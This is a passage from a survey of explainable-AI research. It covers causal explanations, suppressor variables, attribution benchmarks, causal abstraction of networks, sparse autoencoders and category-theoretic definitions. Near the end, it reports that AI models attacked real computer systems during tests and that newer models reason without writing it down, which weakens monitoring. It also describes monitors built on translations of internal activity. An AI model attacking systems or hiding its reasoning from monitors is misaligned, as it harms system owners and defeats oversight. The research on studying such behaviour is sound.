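A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose half of all applicants have savings, whether or not they take a budgeting course. The course may affect nobody, or it may give savings to everyone who would otherwise have none and leave everyone else without any. In either case, a randomised experiment would find that half of each group has savings. Yet someone who took the course and has no savings would also have had none without it under the first model, but would have had savings under the second.

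This result also weakens the claim that the causal model can serve as XAI's ground truth, because to confirm the true equations, researchers would need to see the same person at the same moment both with and without the course. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) concludes, more modestly than Karimi, that causal methods change what counts as an explanation but don't fix XAI, because their assumptions are hard to satisfy in deep learning. Researchers are now relaxing some of those assumptions. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026), for instance, deals with advice when even the causal graph is uncertain.

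Plečko and colleagues add that a counterfactual may be the wrong thing to compute. A student who fails an exam, attends office hours and tries again has the same ability but may have slept better or worse. Likewise, the applicant's extra $2,500 in savings may have come from a year of unusually low expenses. If expenses are higher next time, a raise to $85,000 will not be enough. The counterfactual that Karimi defines as correct, with U held at $2,500, would still be true but would be bad advice.

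### Causes and what the asker knows

A causal model contains many causes, and someone has to decide which of them to give as the explanation. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, make this depend on what the asker already knows. Roughly, they count something as an actual cause of an event if changing it would have prevented the event, perhaps with some other variables set to suitable values. They represent the asker's knowledge as the set of situations that the asker considers possible. An explanation then has to meet four conditions:

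- the event occurs in all of those situations;
- wherever the explanation is true, it is enough to cause the event;
- no smaller part of it would do;
- it is true in some of the situations and false in others, so the asker doesn't already know it.

Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and it takes both matches to burn the forest down. Each arsonist is a cause of the fire. But for someone who thinks lightning might have been responsible, only the two together count as an explanation, because naming one would leave open who the other was. Halpern and Pearl also grade partial explanations. A holiday in the Canary Islands explains Victoria's tan with a goodness of 0.9 if there is a 90 per cent chance that it was sunny there.

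Halpern and Pearl's definition correctly allows a flagpole's height to explain its shadow and not the reverse. It also implies that the true causal model isn't sufficient for an explanation. For example, a loan officer who knows the lender's formula but hasn't seen the file needs to hear about the applicant's savings, while the applicant, who already knows about the savings, needs to hear about the formula. Halpern and Pearl also point out that naming an unknown background factor can create an explanation where there was none, which makes the choice of variables matter even more.

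In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) builds on this work on actual causes and asks which explanations are safe to act on, assuming perfect knowledge of the causal model. In Beckers's version of the lender example, savings are 30 per cent of income plus an initial deposit, and people with over $1 million in savings take out a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan. If a solver ignored combinations that never occur, as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, having a box would count as an abductive explanation of approval, even though taking out a box wouldn't get anyone a loan.

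Another applicant earns $50,000 and made an initial deposit of $25,000. This applicant therefore has savings of $40,000, and the lender approves the application. If the lender says that the income and the deposit are enough, the applicant may spend $20,000 of the savings and then be refused. Beckers therefore requires an explanation to list the variables that nobody should interfere with. The lender should tell the applicant who earns $75,000 that an income of $85,000 would have been enough, provided that savings kept growing with income as before.

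These refinements matter only when some features affect others. Beckers proves that otherwise the causal notions of sufficiency all coincide with the one used in abductive explanations. Values typed into a model don't affect one another, so for questions about the model alone, what guarantees an output is the same on the causal and logical accounts.

Two people who both have the true causal model can still disagree about why a lender approved a loan, because they can use different definitions of a cause. Suppose an applicant has an income of $250,000 and an initial deposit of $50,000, and with that deposit the lender would approve the loan at any income. On Halpern's most recent definition, the income by itself is not a cause of the approval. Beckers counts an income of $250,000 rather than $200,000 as a cause, because the higher income guarantees approval even if the applicant spends all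 the savings, and the lower one doesn't.

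## A two-feature model on which rigorous standards disagree

Exact definitions of explanation can conflict even over a formula as short as x₁ − x₂. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that XAI developers usually design an algorithm without stating which problem it solves, so nobody can tell whether its output is correct. Their main evidence is the suppressor variable, a feature that has no relation to the target (the quantity a model learns to predict) but still improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

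### A feature that cancels noise

One example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model that also uses the patient's age can diagnose the disease more accurately.

A version with invented numbers has four equally common kinds of patient: older ill, older healthy, younger ill and younger healthy. Let s be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let d be 1 for older patients and −1 for younger ones. The blood pressure reading, on an arbitrary scale, is x₁ = s + d, and the recorded age is x₂ = d. The model computes x₁ − x₂, which always equals s. This example is the simplest case of a formula in Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*.

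| Patient | Blood pressure (x₁) | Age (x₂) | Output (x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, older | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ill, younger | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Healthy, older | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy, younger | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Blood pressure alone determines the diagnosis when the reading is 2 or −2. When the reading is 0, the two diagnoses are equally likely, so the best model without age is right 75 per cent of the time. A model that uses only age does no better than guessing, and one that uses both features is always right.

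### Four answers for one patient

For the healthy older patient, the input is (0, 1) and the output is −1, compared with an average output of 0. Four standards give four different accounts of what mattered:

| Standard | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, treating features as independent | 0 | −1 |
| SHAP with conditional expectations | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Logical relevance to the sign of the output | Relevant | Relevant |
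| Association with the target | May be important | Not important |

If SHAP treats the features as independent, age gets all the credit, because this patient's blood pressure reading is exactly average. If it uses conditional expectations, neither the reading nor the patient's age changes the expected output by itself, because half of the patients with a reading of 0 are ill, and so are half of the older patients. Together they lower the expected output to −1, so they share the credit. By the logical standard, both features are relevant because fixing just one of them doesn't guarantee a negative output, even if the solver checks only the four kinds of patient that exist.

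Haufe and colleagues use what they call the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. Age is independent of the illness, so its score must be zero. The property is a necessary condition and doesn't determine how much importance blood pressure should get.

All four answers are correct by their own definitions, but they describe different things. Logical relevance and the independent version of SHAP describe the function x₁ − x₂. The association standard describes how patients' features relate to their illness, a relationship that would be the same if nobody had trained a model. Conditional SHAP mixes the two, since it averages the model's outputs over patients who resemble this one.

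### Whether the model uses age

The obvious reply to Haufe and colleagues is that the model does use age. Changing the recorded age from 1 to −1 while leaving the reading at 0 changes the output from −1 to 1. Wilming and colleagues object to such tests because correlated features can't vary independently in reality, but here the altered input describes a real kind of patient, who is younger and ill.

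The model's dependence on age also matters in practice. If a fault in the hospital's records listed everyone as older, the model would miss every younger patient who is ill, a quarter of all patients. An explanation that gave age a score of zero would not help an engineer find the cause. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging, and Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of the features a model uses in order to remove the rest.

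A doctor is more likely to want to know about the disease. If an explanation attributes the healthy diagnosis entirely to age, the doctor may conclude that old age protects against the disease, or may distrust an accurate model because it uses a factor that medicine considers irrelevant. LIME's developers suggested that doctors could use highlighted symptoms to decide whether to trust a prediction. Haufe and colleagues reply that suppressors make this way of judging predictions unreliable.

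They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If a patient grew older and stayed healthy, the blood pressure reading and the recorded age would rise by the same amount, so the output would stay the same. The model includes age only to remove its effect on the reading. Suppose an auditor sees the score of −1, suspects age discrimination and has age removed from the model. This would introduce an age bias, because a model that used only the blood pressure reading would score older patients 2 points higher on average, although they are ill no more often.

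This is a strong argument against reading influence scores as evidence of bias, but it doesn't show that the correct score for age is zero. An auditor who saw a zero might also have age removed from the formula because it seemed to make no difference. The auditor needs to know both that the formula includes age and that the output doesn't vary with age across patients, and a single score can't convey both.

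The association standard can also accept features that a model ignores. In the earlier loan example, the network ignored an applicant's postcode, which revealed the applicant's income. If income is related to repayment, so is the postcode, and the standard would allow a method to call it important. Wilming and colleagues therefore suggest combining the standards to keep only features that both influence the model and relate to the target. For the healthy older patient, this leaves only the blood pressure reading, which alone does not indicate whether the patient is ill.

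Haufe and colleagues allow for more than one definition of explanation, acknowledging that different users need different information and therefore different standards of correctness. They propose that developers first find out what users need to know, then state it as a formal problem, design a method to solve it, and check the method by proof and on data with known answers. Improvements such as robustness come last. If researchers adopted this proposal, they would share a procedure for setting tests but still have several definitions of explanation.

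### Features that matter only in combination

The association property is also weak because it considers each feature separately. Suppose a target is the product of two independent features, each equal to 1 or −1. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, so the property doesn't allow either to receive any importance, even though together they determine the target completely. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) uses a product of two features to argue that looking at one feature at a time is not enough, but its features take values of 0 and 1, which don't give the independence the argument needs.

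Their alternative changes the Shapley calculation to measure what a feature reveals about the target after someone sets the other features by intervention, instead of observing them. Artificially setting a patient's blood pressure breaks its link with the illness, so age then reveals nothing and scores 0. If someone sets age instead, blood pressure still reveals the illness. For the healthy older patient, blood pressure contributes 0 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, averaging −1/2. The scores add up to −1/2 but the output is −1, so they no longer have the sum property.

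Martin and Haufe also simulated diabetes patients whose body mass index (BMI) affects their blood sugar. Under ordinary Shapley values, a high BMI counted as evidence against diabetes, because it offered another explanation for high blood sugar. Under the new scores, it counted as evidence for diabetes, in line with medical knowledge. But the method requires the causal graph, which is often unknown, and two models must be fitted for every feature and every set of other features.

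For the product of two features, the new method divides the credit equally between them. This is sensible, but it violates the association property because neither feature is associated with the target on its own. Martin and Haufe say their method is guaranteed to have the property only if the causal graph is "faithful", which excludes cases where features affect the target but appear independent of it. So the group's latest method departs from the group's original standard where that standard gives an implausible answer.

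### Tests with known answers

Many popular methods fail the association standard. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the scores that explanation methods give on a two-feature problem like the blood pressure example. LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP gave the suppressor importance whenever the noise in the two features was correlated. A method called Pattern, which measures how strongly each feature varies with the model's output, gave the suppressor zero importance.

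Highlighting suppressors also helps a method pass common tests of faithfulness. These tests remove a feature and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. In the blood pressure example, setting the weight on age to zero raises the average squared error from 0 to 1, so a method that highlights age passes. This result is right for a test of the model, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know about the disease.

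In their 2021 study, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels, to measure the problem on larger inputs. A pattern in the left half of the image depended on the class. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper right corner and in the upper left, where it overlapped the first pattern. A linear model could use the upper right corner to subtract the distracting pattern from the upper left, which made the upper right pixels suppressors.

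Wilming and colleagues then measured how often a method ranked a class-related pixel above an unrelated one, where 0.5 is chance. LIME levelled off at about 0.6 and SHAP did moderately well, while Pattern and three related methods came close to a perfect 1. In the example maps, SHAP, LIME, Anchors and several others gave substantial importance to the upper right corner. Pattern's success is unsurprising, because the benchmark defines the correct pixels as those associated with the class, and Pattern measures almost the same thing.

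In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) moved on to harder problems, in which models had to distinguish images containing T-shaped blocks from images containing L-shaped ones. They tested 16 methods on three kinds of model, using four tasks and three kinds of background. In some images, they smoothed the background noise so that neighbouring pixels were correlated, which turned background pixels into suppressors. This made the explanations worse in most cases, and no method was consistently best. With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector that ignored the model beat nearly all the methods on two of the tasks.

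In one of those two tasks, each shape was either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depended on whether the two shapes matched. Clark, Wilming and Haufe counted every pixel in the shapes as important and said that this fit the association standard. But each shape was brighter equally often in both classes, so no pixel by itself was associated with the class. Their benchmark's answer is reasonable only because they didn't apply the standard strictly.

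Pattern was designed for linear models, and two methods based on it had mixed results in this benchmark. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) has since extended the approach to individual predictions of non-linear models, and Haufe and colleagues report that such extensions have improved benchmark performance.

Other researchers build benchmarks around the model instead. *XAI-Units* (2025) calculates the correct attributions from models with known formulas, relative to a baseline input. For x₁ − x₂ at the input (0, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), this approach would give 0 for blood pressure and −1 for age. A method could therefore get a perfect score for the same answer that fails the association standard. A benchmark score means little unless the benchmark's designers state what the explanation should describe.

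The most recent results suggest that some methods have a problem under either standard. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, some of which had a translucent watermark. One group of models was trained with the watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, a second with it on half of each, and a third without it. The first group clearly relied on the watermark, because their accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (chance is 0.5) when it no longer indicated the class.

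The importance scores from the five attribution methods barely reflected this difference. In all three groups, the methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance when a watermark was present. The watermark's presence in the test photo explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method, while whether it had indicated the class in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. Suppression doesn't explain the result either, because the watermark received the most importance in models trained without watermarks, which couldn't have learned to subtract it.

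Clark, Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to visually prominent parts of an image. When they reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high numbers, two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, even though the picture was unchanged. This is partly due to how such methods work. Integrated Gradients, for instance, compares an image with a reference that is often entirely black, so bright pixels tend to get larger scores. One could defend those scores as explaining why the model's output differs from its output for a black image, but they would not help someone find out whether the model had learned to rely on the watermark.

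## Causal abstraction and the search for a network's real mechanism

Even a correct attribution score doesn't show what a network does with its inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network to find out, but they face far too much detail there. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose a theory of how to simplify a network faithfully, which they offer as the foundation of the field. Roughly, a simple algorithm explains a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

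### An interchange intervention on a network that adds

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. Both orders give the same sum, so researchers can't tell from the network's answers which one it uses. They can find out with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input but replace the activity in one place with the activity recorded there for another input.

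Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives an example in which the hypothesis is that the network computes S, the sum of the first two numbers, and then adds the third.

1. Run the algorithm on 1, 3, 5. S is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6. S is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run it on 1, 3, 5 again, but set S to 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the activity of the neuron that supposedly holds S.
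5. Run the network on 1, 3, 5, but put the recorded activity in that neuron.

If the network now outputs 14, the hypothesis has passed one test. Other outputs would suggest that the neuron holds something else:

| What the neuron holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| First + second | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| First + third | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Second + third | 11 + 1 = 12 |
| Third only | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| The whole sum | 15 |
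| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

A single match could be a coincidence, so the full test covers every pair of inputs. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. If the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, and also agree when the researcher swaps the part that holds the third number, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In general, the requirement is that

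τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

where τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions in the same way. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

An older technique, probing, trains a small model to predict S from the network's activity. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that information, whereas a swap changes the output only if the network uses what was replaced. Attribution methods also measure causal influence, but they would give the neuron a single number, which doesn't show that the neuron combines the first two inputs.

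The 2021 paper also tested the method on the harder problem of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, when both contain words like "every", "no" and "not". A version of the language model BERT got 88 per cent of the test cases right, and an older type of network got 46 per cent. Interchange interventions showed that BERT partly followed the tree-shaped logical procedure used to label the sentences, but found no sign of it in the older network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returns to addition with a real language model, GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares five hypotheses about what each layer holds: the three numbers separately, one of the three possible sums of two numbers, or the total. It uses the example to show the problems with abstractions that are only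 partly faithful.

### What the theory adds to explanation

Geiger and Ibeling's team show that every such simplification combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into one, and merging some of a variable's values. In the bank's network, a researcher might ignore the units that play no part in assessing payment history, treat all the units that respond to missed payments as one variable, and reduce its values to "none", "one" and "several". The last step would fail the test. Two missed payments give the applicant a score of 0.38 and three would give 0.24, so an algorithm that treats them alike can't match the network's scores.

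This partly answers the objection that Woodward's account of causation always favours the lowest level of description. A high-level account can be true of the network without including every weight, and an experiment can check whether it is. But the weights are also a correct description, so the theory doesn't establish that the simpler account is the better explanation. For that, Geiger and colleagues turn to the philosophy of science, citing Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. A good explanation includes the details of the cause that the effect depends on and leaves out the rest. Philosophers also value causes that still produce their effect when background conditions change, which corresponds to ignoring variables safely.

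Geiger and colleagues express about ten existing mechanistic interpretability techniques in the language of causal abstraction, and they do the same for LIME and Integrated Gradients. LIME, for example, becomes an abstraction with only two variables, the input and the output. The theory therefore provides a shared formalism, and interchange interventions might provide a shared test of correctness. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interpretability research on large models as a search for approximate causal abstractions. That description fits current practice better than the exact definition does, but it requires someone to decide how good an approximation has to be.

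### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Several conflicting explanations could still pass a shared test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute even this simple function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

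Explanations often differ because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues ruled out both reasons by requiring every explanation to account for the network's input-output behaviour and to meet the same criteria for validity. Under their definition, two explanations conflict if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

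Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies that researchers use. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour without the rest, and then interpret its neurons. To test this, they enumerated the possible circuits, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and listed every way of interpreting each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activity. The second is to start with an algorithm and search for places in the network where it could be running. For this strategy, they tried two algorithms and kept the mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

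| Strategy | What passed in the example network |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each (about 45,500 in total) |
| Algorithm first | 159 mappings, including at least one for each of the two algorithms |

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other small networks and logic functions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, the only part they could search.

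The totals exaggerate the disagreement, as a list of 24 interpretations of one circuit shows. One neuron in the circuit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. It can be read as a gate for "not both" or a gate for "neither", depending on whether the cutoff is placed between the two lower levels or the two higher ones. Describing the neuron as counting the ones avoids that choice. Other interpretations on the list differ only in what the final gate would do if both its inputs were 0, which never happens when the network runs normally.

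The interchange test can still rule out explanations. In the network containing that circuit, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and only four had a valid mapping. Papers in the field often refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there were only one. Given these results, passing the usual tests is evidence that an explanation fits the network, but not that it is the network's only mechanism.

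### Stricter criteria

One response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account just because it has one extra neuron. In their experiments, preferring smaller circuits still left more than one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues see more promise in applying causal abstraction more strictly. Interchange intervention accuracy tests only the parts of the network that an explanation includes, whereas the full theory also requires causal evidence that any neuron left out doesn't matter. They also suggest combining several kinds of test, as neuroscientists do, so that an explanation has to pass more than one.

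Large networks might also be less ambiguous because they are trained on more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four, and then did not change significantly. But adding neurons increased the number of explanations, and a large language model has both more neurons and more tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such models, but they want anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size to show that it does.

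### Limits on how an algorithm may map to a network

The test also depends on which translations between network and algorithm are allowed. An algorithm's variable may correspond to a single neuron, to a direction in the activity of many neurons, or to some more complicated pattern. Most researchers allow only directions, which they can find with a linear map, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction.

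Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes trivial without a limit on how complicated the map between network and algorithm can be. Given a few assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it. Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the network's activity, run the algorithm itself, and select a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

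The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be found from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and tested them on new examples. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to, so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm used the order in which the names were repeated. With a complex non-linear map, it perfectly matched language models whose weights were still random. It could also be matched to small trained models that had never learned the task. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only for a fully trained larger model, and it improved roughly as the model learned.

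Complex maps didn't always succeed. In another task, an algorithm that copied part of the input stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained, because the network seemed to hold the information.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result, and the experiments suggest that it also distinguishes trained from untrained networks. But it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, so it may miss a real mechanism. If any map is allowed, the mechanism found may come from the map rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks. Causal abstraction therefore can't test correctness without a theory of how networks store information, which it doesn't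 provide.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

Researchers disagree about that theory. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If superposition is the cause, individual neurons are the wrong units to study.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find meaningful features in a network's activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's activity accurately from many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Accuracy and sparsity don't define a concept. A feature that is active for applicants with missed payments may get the label "missed payments", but the training doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network uses it to represent missed payments.

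Researchers can check a feature's label by using the feature to steer the model's behaviour. In the benchmark that Moshkovitz and colleagues cite, simpler techniques steered better. A feature that steers poorly could still describe the network correctly, but the result makes it harder to defend these features as useful while their definition remains unsettled.

Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for an influential early image model, and instead blames flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools for studying it. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons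 as "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation".

If they are right, researchers would have a reason to map algorithms directly onto neurons, a much tighter limit than allowing any linear map. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the earlier experiments give some reason for caution. Maps that used single neurons generally gave the worst match in Sutter and colleagues' tests on small networks. The tens of thousands of circuit interpretations for XOR also assigned each logic gate to a single neuron, so choosing neurons as the units can still leave many explanations.

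### Useful explanations instead of complete ones

Another response to this ambiguity is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that correctly predicts what an intervention will do.

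This view has already come up in a dispute over interchange interventions. Critics argued that swapping activity can trigger "dormant" pathways, which the network doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent its mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that people can still use the resulting explanation to predict and manipulate the model. Both sides can be right, since an explanation may help people control a network without describing how it ordinarily produces its output.

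Two leading research teams have since moved towards practical goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress by experiment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, announced on 3 December 2026. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction.

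Lindsey gives several reasons. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier. The need is also more urgent, because people have been able to monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic also needs to investigate why its models have done things such as attacking real computer systems during tests. The company already uses monitors based on translations of internal activity in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

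The update means that a team long committed to full explanations now expects more from partial ones. It is a decision about research priorities, and doesn't refute causal abstraction or show that a full explanation is impossible. A monitor can be judged simply by whether it catches bad behaviour that people can confirm by other means. An investigation into a past incident is harder to judge by usefulness alone. One account might attribute an attack to the model's belief that it was in a simulation, and another to recklessness about the evidence. The two accounts may call for different changes in training, so investigators would need to know which is true of the model, even if both had predicted the attack.

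## General definitions from category theory and symmetry

Causal abstraction deals with what happens inside a network, but other researchers want definitions that cover every kind of model and explanation. In the *XAI Handbook* (2021), Palacio and colleagues tried to settle the field's vocabulary. They defined an explanation as the process of describing facts in a way that makes related matters easier to understand, but this definition doesn't specify which facts to describe or how to tell whether understanding has improved. In *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (2023), Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues set out to replace such informal definitions with mathematical ones.

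### Objects, arrows and feedback

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. In the loan example, the objects could be the sets of possible applications, scores and decisions. The network is an arrow from applications to scores, and the threshold of 0.50 is an arrow from scores to decisions. When one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow, here from applications to decisions. Every object also has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged.

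Barbiero and colleagues describe learning with five objects: inputs X, outputs Y, correct answers Y*, parameters P (such as a network's weights) and explanations E. Two arrows connect them:

model or explainer: X × P → Y × E

optimiser: Y* × Y × P → P

The first arrow takes an input and the current parameters and returns an output and an explanation. The second uses the correct answer to produce new parameters, which the first arrow uses in the next round. For an ordinary network, the set of explanations E contains a single, dummy element, so the network returns no real explanation. An explainer is an arrow of the same form that does return real explanations.

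An explanation is either a set of sentences in a formal language or an interpretation that gives the symbols in those sentences meaning. For example, the sentence "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane" is an explanation of the first kind, and its truth function, which gives the sentence's truth value in every case, is an explanation of the second kind.

Suppose a developer trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the bank's network. In this notation, the tree looks like this:

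| Object | For the decision tree |
|---|---|
| Input | An application, paired with the network's decision on it |
| Parameters | The tree's questions and cut-off values |
| Output | The tree's own decision |
| Correct answer | The network's decision |
| Explanation | The rule that the tree applies to the application |

A method that also needed the network's weights would include them in its input. The notation therefore shows what access a method requires. An outside auditor who can't see the weights could use the tree or LIME, but not a gradient method.

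The definition requires an explanation to consist of sentences but doesn't require them to be true. Suppose the tree produces the rule "refuse anyone with at least two missed payments and €10,000 of debt", but an applicant with exactly that record and an income of €40,000 scores 0.52 and gets the loan. The rule still counts as an explanation, and so would the same rule with "refuse" changed to "approve". Hempel and Oppenheim had made truth a requirement in 1948.

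*Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Giannini, Fioravanti et al., 2024), the published version of the theory, claims to provide "an unambiguous language" for describing concepts, algorithms and systems, which is a reasonable claim for a shared formalism. The 2023 version also claims to give the first formal definition of "explanation", although Halpern and Pearl had already published one that distinguishes good explanations from bad ones.

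Barbiero and colleagues use their language to compare LIME with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights parts of an image. Both can be written as a list of statements that certain features (for LIME) or pixels (for Grad-CAM) are relevant. If the number of items is the same, anyone can turn a highlighted image into a bar chart of feature importance and back without losing information. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that user studies comparing such displays test the display, not what the explanation can express. This is a useful warning for study designers, but the two methods calculate relevance differently and may pick out different pixels, and the notation gives no reason to prefer either list.

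The theory does not exclude any existing method either. Barbiero and colleagues believe it could describe any known learning process, with or without explanations, and they consider this generality a strength.

### Rules that contradict each other

A later use of category theory does identify explanations that must fail. Some methods explain a network by rounding its inputs and outputs to "low" or "high" and then writing logical rules. *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong with a function that adds two numbers between 0 and 1 and caps the total at 1. Suppose the numbers are two warning signs about a borrower, and the bank treats a total of 0.5 or more as risky. A borrower with signs of 0.2 and 0.2 totals 0.4, which is safe, while one with 0.2 and 0.4 totals 0.6, which is risky. With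 a cut-off of 0.5, all four signs round to "low", so the rule "both signs are low" is given as the explanation for both the safe result and the risky one.

Fioravanti and colleagues call a function f coherent if rounding its inputs first makes no difference to the rounded output:

round(f(x)) = round(f(round(x)))

They prove that coherent functions form a category, and that rounding gives a functor from it to the category of logical functions. A functor is a map between categories that preserves composition, so someone can explain each stage of a coherent network separately and combine the results into a correct explanation of the whole.

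Without coherence, combining the explanations of separate stages can give a wrong result. Suppose the first stage of a network turns every low input into 0.2, and the second turns 0 into 0 and anything above 0 into 1. Rounding each stage separately turns the 0.2 into 0, so the combined explanation predicts a low output for a low input, but the network outputs 1.

This is a definite prediction, but it doesn't need category theory, because a rule that describes two inputs identically can't be right about both if the model treats them differently. Coherence is also a demanding condition, because it requires the decision to depend only on which side of its cut-off each input falls. The bank's formula doesn't meet this condition, since a higher income gradually offsets more debt.

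Fioravanti and colleagues therefore look for ways to repair incoherent functions. They prove that no repair can both leave every coherent function unchanged and always preserve composition. They instead repair each stage, then combine the repaired versions, so the guarantee applies to the repaired model, not the one the bank uses.

They tested this on the function with the two added numbers, using a Logic Explained Network, a neural network that produces logical rules along with its predictions. Most of the 1,000 test points were in or near the region where rounding fails. The original rules matched the network's predictions 67.1 per cent of the time for one class and 75.7 per cent for the other. After the repair, both figures were 83.8 per cent.

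The repair adds a marker for inputs where coherence fails, so the rule for a risky borrower becomes "the first sign is high or the marker is on". But for this function, the marker is on exactly when the total reaches 0.5 and neither sign does on its own, so it reveals the answer in the difficult cases without explaining it. The experiment compared the repaired rules only with the unrepaired ones, not with Anchors or any other rule-based method.

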